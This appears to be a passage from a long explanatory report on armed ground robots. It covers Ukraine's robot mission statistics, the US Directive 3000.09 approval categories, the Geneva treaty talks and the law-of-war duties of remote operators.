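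*Nove razsežnosti vojne*, an article on the Slovenian news site Siol.net, names one of the channels as the pro-war Voyenny Osvedomitel, which called this the largest visually documented clash involving ground robots in the war. A pro-war channel has an obvious interest in making a Russian victory look impressive, and a larger attack does that. Defense Express treats the numbers as unconfirmed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won, but argues that their win won't matter much because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots and the next 28 might get through.

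24 Канал says the real victory was the precedent, since no Ukrainian infantry were lost in the attack. This matters if the army would otherwise have sent infantry. But if the robots took no ground, the army could also have avoided casualties by not attacking. The attack could still have been useful if it made the Russians reveal positions or use up drones they needed elsewhere, but none of the accounts reports such a gain.

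At DevDroid's prices, the 28 robots would have cost between $840,000 and $1.4 million, which is cheap by military standards. Finding enough operators may have been harder than paying for the robots. With a driver and a navigator for each robot, as in Eugene's supply company, the attack would have needed 56 operators at once, as well as drone pilots.

### How much of the work is combat

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 203,019 robot missions in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026). The table lists its December figures alongside others published during the year, including those in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

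| Month in 2026 | Ministry's figure in December | Different figure published earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | |
| March | 9,072 | |
| April | 11,028 | "more than 7,000" (CEPA, quoting the defence minister) |
| May | 14,059 | |
| June | 16,663 | 16,676, then 16,664 (UNITED24 Media) |
| July | 19,935 | 19,940 (UNITED24 Media) |
| August | 25,136 | 25,143 (UNITED24 Media) |
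| September | 28,491 | |
| October | 31,395 | 31,398 (Farrell) |
| November | 31,769 | |

Most of the differences are tiny, and the later figure is always lower. Units record missions in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at the state agency Brave1 then check them, so the specialists may have rejected a few missions after the first announcement. The April discrepancy is larger. The Lowy Institute quotes the same minister giving the same number without naming the month, and the number fits January or February, so CEPA may have attached an old figure to April.

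Monthly growth in missions per day slowed from about 26% in August to about 5% in November. One month isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a shortage of robots or operators, or the weather.

Units earn points for successful missions and can exchange those points for equipment. This gives them a reason to report every supply run, and perhaps to split one large delivery into several small ones. The mission count leaves out failures, so it doesn't show how often missions succeed.

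The ministry's total covers only supply and evacuation, according to both Ukrinform and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Farrell writes that the October figure "includes" those missions and that the vast majority are simple supply runs, so it is unclear whether the figure includes any attacks. The army's wording also makes attacks hard to count. When asked how many combat tasks his corps had carried out with robots, an officer of the 7th Corps said it had completed more than 8,000 successful missions in 2026, over 600 of them evacuations, but gave no separate number for attacks (Ukrinform's *У 7-му корпусі ДШВ за рік виконали понад 8 тисяч місій* (2026)).

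The best public estimate of the armed share of robot tasks is indirect. Drawing on ministry data and Bidochko's study, Farr (2026) says in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that roughly 19 of every 20 tasks in the units with the most robots are supply or evacuation. Armed tasks are therefore at most about 5% of the total in those units, and the share may be lower because the remainder may include work such as laying mines. Units with few robots may use them differently.

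Assaults with gun robots are much rarer still. In September, UNITED24 Media put the number so far at "dozens". Even 100 would be fewer than one per 1,000 missions the ministry had counted by the end of August. The assault count may leave out other fighting, such as guard duty like the 45-day case and attacks with robots full of explosives.

In January, Kuzio gave a lower estimate, putting supply and evacuation at about half of robot use and citing a report from September 2025. Supply runs have multiplied since then, which may explain part of the difference. The figure might also be a share of the types of job robots do, rather than of the number of missions.

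### Russian robots

Russia also uses ground robots mostly for supply, and has armed some of them, including the Kurier that Ukrainian drones destroyed near Pokrovsk. The Lowy Institute reports that Russian use rose sharply during the winter of 2025. It also mentions a swarm concept called Roy, a combat robot called Cultivator and work on robots that launch FPV drones. These suggest what Russia wants, but the institute doesn't report any of them fighting in a battle.

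Ukraine's figures for Russian ground robot losses are hard to reconcile. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) contrasts that claim with the General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. Both figures could be correct, because a hit doesn't always destroy a robot and Ukrainian crews may hit the same one twice. Neither figure separates armed robots from unarmed ones. Ukraine also says the losses force Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs, which suggests that many of the robots were carrying cargo.

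### Can robots replace infantry?

Several Ukrainian commanders think robots will take over much of the infantry's work. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has said units that use ground robots heavily could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and up to 80% fewer later. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, predicted in 2024 that aerial drones and ground robots would eventually replace infantry altogether.

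Their best evidence is Operation Vivaldi. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, said that robots did up to 80% of the supply work and 90% of the evacuations, and replaced about 6,000 infantrymen in the most dangerous places. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports that a battalion commander also put the supply figure at 80%. The corps says the offensive regained 277 square kilometres, although 24 Канал had earlier reported just over 176. Infantry also took part, so the gains were not due to robots alone.

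The number of soldiers a supply robot replaces is easy to exaggerate. The 3rd Assault Brigade reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month, which the Lowy Institute compares to 10,000 soldiers each carrying 20 kg. But about 330 soldiers could have carried those 10,000 loads in a month if each carried one a day. Zinkevych's figure of 6,000 may come from a better method, but 24 Канал doesn't explain how he got it.

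Analysts outside Ukraine are more cautious. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) called the capture announced in April a milestone but warned against overstating its significance. Infantry can climb, jump and wade across ground that stops wheeled and tracked robots. Most robots still depend on a constant control link. They also need operators, so they don't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. RAND therefore expects robots to matter most in support roles for the foreseeable future.

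Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told Noone that Ukraine's advantage over Russia in using Starlink may not last. But Tollast is more optimistic than RAND about the technology. He expects more raids like the one on Kinburn and thinks Ukraine will probably achieve full autonomy at scale. Noone adds that even the latest machine-vision systems struggle on the churned-up ground between the lines.

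The two sides agree about supply and evacuation, where robots already do much of the work. They also agree more about the near future than the slogans suggest. Biletskyi himself expects soldiers to remain for tasks that machines can't perform, and the "drone-assault units" that the Defence Ministry announced in April combine drones, ground robots and infantry. The two sides disagree mainly about the last few hundred metres, where somebody has to clear a trench, search a building and stay there.

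Replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would also take far more robots than Ukraine makes. Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics estimated the need at 150,000 to 200,000 a year, three to four times the goal for 2026, though her company sells robots, so she has a reason to give a high number. The army would also have to rebuild its positions. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will need to be wider, smoother and better covered so that robots can move through them.

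Ukraine could test Biletskyi's 30% figure by comparing how many infantry and robot crew members similar brigades need per kilometre of front, with and without many robots. The General Staff has reported that robots cut casualties by up to 30%, according to the Modern War Institute, but a brigade could lose far fewer soldiers and still need just as many infantry.

### How much the software does

People still do most of the driving and shooting. The table separates accounts of combat from what makers and units say they have built or are developing.

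| Task | In accounts of combat | Claimed or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | An operator steers through the cameras | Navigation without an operator (Lowy Institute, 24 Канал) |
| Finding a target | Drone crews and operators study video, sometimes with software that highlights positions | DevDroid's detection system, which uses several cameras, including thermal ones |
| Aiming | An operator points the gun by remote control | Digital fire control on UArmor's Protector robot (Kuzio) |
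| Firing | An operator fires | No ground robot in these accounts chooses and shoots people by itself |

The strongest claim about self-driving concerns a tactic that the Third Army Corps calls Griffon. 24 Канал says that heavy drones drop ground robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, and that the robots then move to their targets autonomously. EconoTimes reports a commander's account of one such drop, of a single robot carrying explosives, but the account doesn't support the claim of self-driving. "Autonomously" could mean anything from following a few satellite positions to recognising a bunker, and an operator may have been steering over a satellite link the whole time. This matters a great deal if the robot explodes on arrival, because a person should look at the target first.

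Software that finds targets is closer to ordinary use. According to the Lowy Institute, DevDroid's system helps operators detect people and movement at longer range. The operator still decides, but a box around a figure on the screen can influence that decision, particularly at night or over a poor link. The institute gives no rates of missed or false detections. UNITED24 Media reports that the Lava regiment is developing AI-assisted control systems for Khartiia's robots.

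Automated gun turrets may advance fastest against drones. The Modern War Institute says that Ukraine is testing one called Sky Sentinel in combat. Targeting a small object in the sky is much simpler than telling Russian soldiers from Ukrainian soldiers in similar muddy clothes, or from villagers who never left. Before an army moves such software from an air-defence turret to a ground robot, it should test whether the software can tell these people apart and publish how often it fails.

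## Approving an armed robot: national reviews and treaty talks

Before soldiers use a new armed robot in war, lawyers should decide whether its use would be lawful, and engineers should test whether it works. In the United States, three senior Pentagon officials must also approve some weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before troops receive them. Most armed ground robots do not need that approval, because a person aims and fires them.

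### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and Britain have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it requires similar reviews under its own rules. Its main policy on weapons with autonomous functions, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires lawyers to check every planned purchase or modification of such a weapon against domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

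A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether its design causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. A standard machine gun passes easily. Once engineers mount it on a robot, the reviewer must also consider the cameras, the control link and the software, because they affect whom the gun hits. A lawful gun can hit a passer-by if its commands arrive late, as they could in early versions of SWORDS.

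If software picks the targets, a lawyer can't judge the weapon without test results. Suppose a sentry gun meets 1,000 civilians in trials and shoots at none of them. By the 3/N rule used earlier for uncommanded movements, the army can be 95% confident only that the gun would shoot at fewer than about three civilians in every 1,000. At that rate, on a road that 200 civilians use each day, the gun would shoot at a civilian every day or two.

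Article 36 doesn't oblige a government to publish its findings. It also doesn't define how much a weapon has to change before it counts as new. That matters in Ukraine, where lawyers can hardly review every maker's model and every workshop conversion separately. They could review a whole class, such as small robots whose operator fires a standard machine gun, and do another review when somebody adds software that selects targets.

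### Testing

The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests of hardware and software against an enemy who adapts. The tests should show that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request operator input. These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so a weapon must be tested even if a person picks its target. If engineers later change the software, testers have to check that the change hasn't weakened a critical safety feature.

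The department counts jamming, decoys, coding errors and operators' mistakes among the causes of failure. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no number for an acceptable level. An overseer should ask who set that number for a particular robot, and whether they did so before or after seeing the results.

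The offices that support this work are short of people and money. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October GAO audit in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. According to figures from the audit in Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the division that coordinates responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. By April the department had still not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Weapons that use AI have to be consistent with that plan, so officials are checking them against a plan that is only a little more than half carried out.

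The Pentagon also wants to test faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) made 13 recommendations based on how leading companies test complex products in repeated rounds and get them to market quickly. This approach suits a robot whose software changes often, as long as each round includes the safety tests.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, however sophisticated the machine is. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Software may find and track targets, suggest them to the operator, and choose when to fire. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, doesn't count as a specific group. A weapon that an operator sends out to attack any tank it finds is therefore autonomous.

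It remains autonomous if a person watches and can stop it. The department calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or cyber capabilities. Among the weapons it does cover, four kinds need no senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment rather than people)
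- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

Every other autonomous weapon goes to the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research joins them to decide whether formal development can begin, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them to decide whether the weapon can be fielded. They have to verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they also check that trained operators can readily understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

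Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the Army couldn't avoid the review by calling three robots in a war zone a trial. The officials must review an approved system again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. An American programme that updated its robots as quickly as Ukrainian makers do would constantly have to decide whether a change was substantial, and the directive sets no measurable threshold.

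Outsiders can't tell how strict the Pentagon's review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official wouldn't comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) asked later that year whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapons, and it did not answer.

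### Does a person have to be in the loop?

US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target, though people often describe it that way. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase never appears in the Defense Department's policy. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

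The directive instead requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require them to control it manually. In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon.

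A commander might therefore meet the standard without seeing any of a sentry gun's targets, by studying its test results and switching it on for one night along an empty stretch of fence. The commander would have a much weaker case for meeting the standard if the gun were beside a village road.

Some flexibility is reasonable because nobody has time to approve each shot from a gun that shoots down mortar shells, while the operator of a gun guarding a road may have several minutes. But a flexible standard is hard to enforce, because a commander can argue afterwards that very little judgment was appropriate. An overseer will learn more by asking how long the gun may stay switched on, what ground it covers, what it may fire at and who can stop it.

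### Sorting five machines

The table applies the 2023 text to five machines, assuming that the US military wants to field each of them.

| Machine | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Disposal robot with a bomb-disabling tool | Not a weapon system | No |
| SWORDS-type gun fired by hand | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| Robot that tracks a target its operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
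| Supervised gun defending a base | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No for incoming drones or shells, yes for people |
| Sentry that picks people itself | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

**The disposal robot** uses its tool to break up bombs, so it falls outside the directive, which doesn't cover unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. If a crew put an explosive on its arm to kill somebody, as police did in Dallas, the robot would be a weapon in any ordinary sense. It still wouldn't need senior approval, because a person would pick the target and set off the charge, but military lawyers ought to review the new use.

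The hand-fired gun may not count as semi-autonomous, because no software helps to aim it. But it engages only targets that the operator selects, which fits the definition, and the department lists remotely operated armed platforms in the directive's statement of purpose. The gun doesn't need senior review either way. But if it isn't semi-autonomous, the directive's rules on testing and clear controls may not apply to it, and the buyer has to rely on ordinary safety rules. The Army reviewed the safety of SWORDS under such rules six years before the first version of the directive.

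The tracking robot can keep its gun on the target and choose when to fire, provided that the operator picked that target. If the target runs behind a wall, the software might lock on to the next person who appears. The weapon is autonomous if its maker designed it to find a replacement target by itself. If the switch was a fault, the weapon has failed a basic requirement.

It is unclear whether a robot needs senior approval if it has an autonomous mode that the unit promises never to use. The text of the policy exempts only weapons without such a mode, but in the accompanying flow chart the only test is whether the department intends to use the weapon semi-autonomously. A Pentagon working group advises on whether a weapon needs approval, and a buyer should get its answer in writing. The directive also instructs officials to have programmes document why a weapon is exempt, so an overseer can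 ask for that document.

The same distinction applies to robots that drive into a shelter and explode. Such a robot is semi-autonomous if the operator picked the shelter, even if it drives there by itself, and autonomous if it searches for a shelter and chooses one.

A base-defence gun needs no senior approval if an operator can stop it and it fires only at things like drones, rockets and shells during a sudden or massed attack. It loses that exemption if it also targets people climbing the fence. A truck speeding towards the gate is less clear, because it is equipment with a person inside. The exemption covers "materiel", and the directive refers readers to a separate military dictionary for the meaning of that word. Soldiers in Iraq often mistook confused drivers for bombers, so a unit that wants software to decide whether to fire on a truck should seek the senior review even if its lawyers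 find a legal way to avoid it.

Under the US directive, a sentry robot that selects people as targets needs approval even if an operator supervises it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those that target materiel. It would still need approval if it fired sponge-tipped bullets, since the directive also covers non-lethal force. South Korea's SGR-A1 would belong in this category if, as some sources say, it can fire at people without an operator's approval, but the directive binds only the US military.

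### The revision ordered in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, called the 2023 text the first major update in over ten years, so a yearly review would be a big change.

No revision of the directive is known to have been published as of early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without making it public. Members of Congress can find out more easily, because the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2023 version remains the best public guide, and anyone signing a contract for an armed robot should ask which version governs it.

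The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives few clues about the new text. Trump wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also wants rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. The memorandum doesn't mention the senior review, so the Pentagon could cite it to justify either a looser or a stricter process.

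Analysts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That definition could cover a program running on a server far from any robot. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update.

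The president also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An army has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its weapons during a war, but if the maker can't disable a robot with a dangerous fault, the army needs its own quick way to do so.

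Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the rushed timetable a week after the order. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace in allied countries after an accident. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident.

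Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and who was working to prevent civilian harm. He was criticising a text that the Pentagon hadn't written yet, so he couldn't know whether it would weaken anything. But his point about deception is a strong argument against shortening the tests, because a weapon that works on a quiet test range may fail when someone feeds it false information.

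The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to adopt such weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with some of the powers of a military service. Under the directive, the services submit weapons for approval and combatant commanders use them. US Special Operations Command already does both. If the new command does too, the revised directive should make clear who checks its requests before they reach the senior officials.

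### What Congress has to be told

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As the directive is worded, the waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, now requires the defense secretary to tell Congress's defense committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The requirement also covers any later version of the directive, so the Pentagon can't end it by issuing a new one. However, troops could use a weapon for weeks before the committees hear about it. The rushed development of SWORDS is a good reason for the committees to examine any urgently approved weapon closely.

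Until the end of 2029, the secretary must also report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any legal reviews. The committees can therefore learn more about the senior review than the public can.

A pending defence bill would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump's order. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own directive. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The committee still supports autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to make the most of them.

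The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). That could be difficult if the enemy jams a robot sentry's control link. If Congress wants a person to keep watching, it should specify whether the gun must lock when monitoring is interrupted.

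The Senate draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could have helped overseers check the rumours about SWORDS. But the bill would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work while the department is asking to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

The House version would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines could cover software that draws a box around a suspected soldier on an operator's screen, which wouldn't need senior approval as long as the operator still picks the target.

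### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a text containing elements for a possible agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls their report heavily watered down and says Russia and the United States had gradually weakened it.

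US policy uses the word "judgment", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants "meaningful human control". The difference matters because a commander can exercise judgment before switching on a weapon and then leave it alone, whereas human control, on most readings, also requires somebody to be able to limit or stop the attack later. A sentry gun that nobody can reach by radio might meet the US wording but would be much less likely to meet the ICRC's.

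In November the CCW's parties met for a five-day Review Conference, which had the power to start treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. The wording then changed, according to Løvold, who favours a treaty.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
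| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
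| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft this instrument. According to Jurist, governments will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". It gives the experts a clearer task than more discussion would have, but Russia or the United States can still block a binding text.

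### The case for and against a treaty

The United States prefers voluntary rules. In a 2018 paper, it argued that software can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less danger to civilians, so a ban could rule out weapons that would save lives. American officials have also said that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its rivals do.

Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow hadn't authorised any negotiations.

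Russia and the United States are right that existing law applies. An army that fires a sentry gun at civilians can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. But a buyer can't tell from the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants how many mistakes are too many, or how long a gun may run without supervision. A treaty could set limits on where, when and against whom an army may use such a gun.

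Governments that want a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol at the conference. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Congressional Research Service puts the number that want an outright ban at about 30, so the 98 could still disagree a great deal about what to prohibit.

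The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to clear and immediate negotiations on a binding instrument. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others with limits on what they target and where and when they are used, and with requirements for human supervision. Its proposal would ban the sentry in the table but would probably still allow the base-defence gun to shoot down drones.

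A treaty without Russia and the United States would leave two of the most important military powers free to continue. Løvold nevertheless concludes that states that want binding rules will have to negotiate them outside the CCW, which would remove the veto. Such a treaty wouldn't bind Russian forces in Ukraine, but it could still influence what its members buy and how they fight alongside allies.

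### Would a treaty cover remotely fired robots?

SWORDS-type robots and the machine-gun robots in Ukraine are probably not autonomous weapons, as long as an operator chooses the target and fires. Governments haven't agreed on a definition, but the United Nations describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

A robot that tracks people and suggests which ones an operator should shoot would probably fall outside a treaty, although that depends on how the treaty defines the weapons it covers. A treaty covering any weapon whose software identifies targets might include this robot. If the treaty covered only weapons that also select and fire at targets by themselves, an army could keep the software and have an operator approve its suggestions without checking them. A government that wants to prevent this needs rules on how much time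 and information the operator must have.

Even with a treaty on autonomous weapons, remotely fired robots would still need a legal review, and their users would have to obey the law of armed conflict. The treaty would not address a poor camera picture, a late shot or an operator who fires at the wrong person.

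## Deciding to fire: the law of armed conflict at the controls

A robot that has passed its weapon review can still be used to kill someone unlawfully, because the law of armed conflict also governs each attack. An operator who fires a gun by remote control has the same legal duties as a soldier who fires one by hand. But the operator sees less of the scene than a soldier standing there would, and is usually in less danger.

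### Is this person a lawful target?

Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires weapon reviews, also contains the rules on distinction and precautions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies two of the treaty's articles as particularly relevant to autonomous weapons. Article 51 protects civilians from attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take.

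An operator may fire on an enemy soldier at any time, even one who is asleep or walking away, unless the soldier has surrendered, has been captured, or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit group Article 36, says that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A villager who carries ammunition to a machine-gun team during a battle is taking part, but one who sells the team bread is not. The operator may be unable to tell them apart on a robot's screen if both are carrying boxes.

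The protocol requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. The United States never joined the treaty, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that there was no legal presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has required attackers to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the Department of Defense, stressed that commanders could still decide quickly and in good faith based on the information they had.

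Neither text specifies how certain an operator must be. Arthur van Coller's *Redefining Doubt*, published on the US Military Academy's law-of-war blog, Articles of War, compares national rules and finds that Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, on the same blog, Brian Cox, who has advised US commanders on targeting, objects to the American revision. He thinks a lawyer can't usefully tell a commander to presume that a target is a civilian without explaining how much evidence overcomes the presumption. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar who supports the revision, says that attackers must positively conclude that the target is military, although some uncertainty may remain.

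Van Coller would have soldiers "treat" a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, instead of presuming anything. This is the most useful wording for an operator because it makes clear that they should hold fire and keep looking in the meantime.

When an operator identifies someone as an enemy soldier, the chance of error depends on the proportion of civilians in the area as well as the quality of the picture. A camera that is good enough for the front may therefore be far too poor for a village. Suppose an operator recognises 90% of enemy soldiers and mistakes 10% of civilians for soldiers. On a stretch of front where 90% of the people are enemy soldiers, 100 sightings would produce 81 correct identifications of soldiers and one civilian mistaken for a soldier. In a village where 90% are civilians, 100 sightings would produce nine of each, so half of the people the operator took for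 soldiers would be civilians.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Ukraine has changed its drone training to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, partly in response to Russian violations. This may do little harm in areas that civilians have left, but operators could keep the habit when they move to a town where many civilians remain.

### Checking a target from a safe distance

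Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, in Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, quote ICRC guidance that the certainty required of an attacker depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake could do to the attacker's own forces or to people the law protects. If only a robot is at risk on the attacker's side, the operator can usually take longer to decide.

Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the loop* (2013) points out that the law of armed conflict has never required a fair fight, and that armies have a legitimate interest in reducing the danger to their own soldiers. That interest justifies sending the robot. But once the soldiers are out of danger, the operator can't cite their safety as a reason for not checking the target again before firing.

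Soldiers are sometimes still in danger when a robot is used. If a robot is guarding a trench and a group with a rocket launcher is approaching, the soldiers in the trench may be killed or wounded if the operator delays. The operator should then weigh the risk to those soldiers, which is different from the risk to the machine.

With more time, an operator can zoom in, drive the robot to another angle, ask a drone crew what they see from above, or call out through a loudspeaker. Each of these may expose the robot, so a commander should tell operators beforehand how much risk to the robot they must accept to identify someone. Without that instruction, an operator may worry more about losing a $50,000 machine than about firing too early.

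A second source helps only if it is accurate and shows the same place. Leins and Durham ask whether commanders can judge the reliability of data from commercial satellites and software companies, and who is responsible if the data are wrong. If the robot's camera and the drone's camera show different houses, the operator may become more confident without having any more evidence. The operator can at least check that a landmark on the robot's screen also appears beside the target in the drone's picture.

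### Policing rules at a checkpoint

Most people an operator sees at a checkpoint in a town that an army occupies or polices are not fighters, and stricter rules can apply there. The 1907 Hague Regulations require an occupying army to maintain public order, which is largely police work. The United Nations' 1990 principles for law-enforcement officials allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

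| | Fighting an enemy force | Policing a road or town |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the operator may shoot | Enemy fighters, unless they have surrendered or are defenceless | People who pose an imminent threat to life |
| Milder measures first? | Not generally required against a fighter | Yes, if they could work |
| Warning | Before attacks that may affect civilians, if circumstances permit | Before firing, unless the warning itself would endanger somebody or be pointless |
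| Danger to bystanders | Must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Officers must minimise it, and force must fit the threat |

Lawyers have had a similar argument about drones. *Use of Unmanned Systems to Combat Terrorism* describes critics who say that the United States is not in an armed conflict with groups such as al-Qaeda, and that human rights law therefore governs the force it uses against them.

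Both columns of the table can apply on the same road. Someone driving a car bomb at a checkpoint is taking part in hostilities, but the operator may not know whether an approaching driver is an attacker or just confused. Because a driver must be treated as a civilian in case of doubt, the operator should start with the policing rules and abandon them only on evidence of an attack. A missed stop signal is weak evidence, because many innocent Iraqi drivers missed one.

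Governments disagree about how far human rights law binds their soldiers abroad. The United States has long argued that its main human rights treaty does not apply outside its territory. An operator can't settle that dispute while a car approaches, so the commander should write the stricter limit into the rules of engagement.

### May an operator kill to protect the robot?

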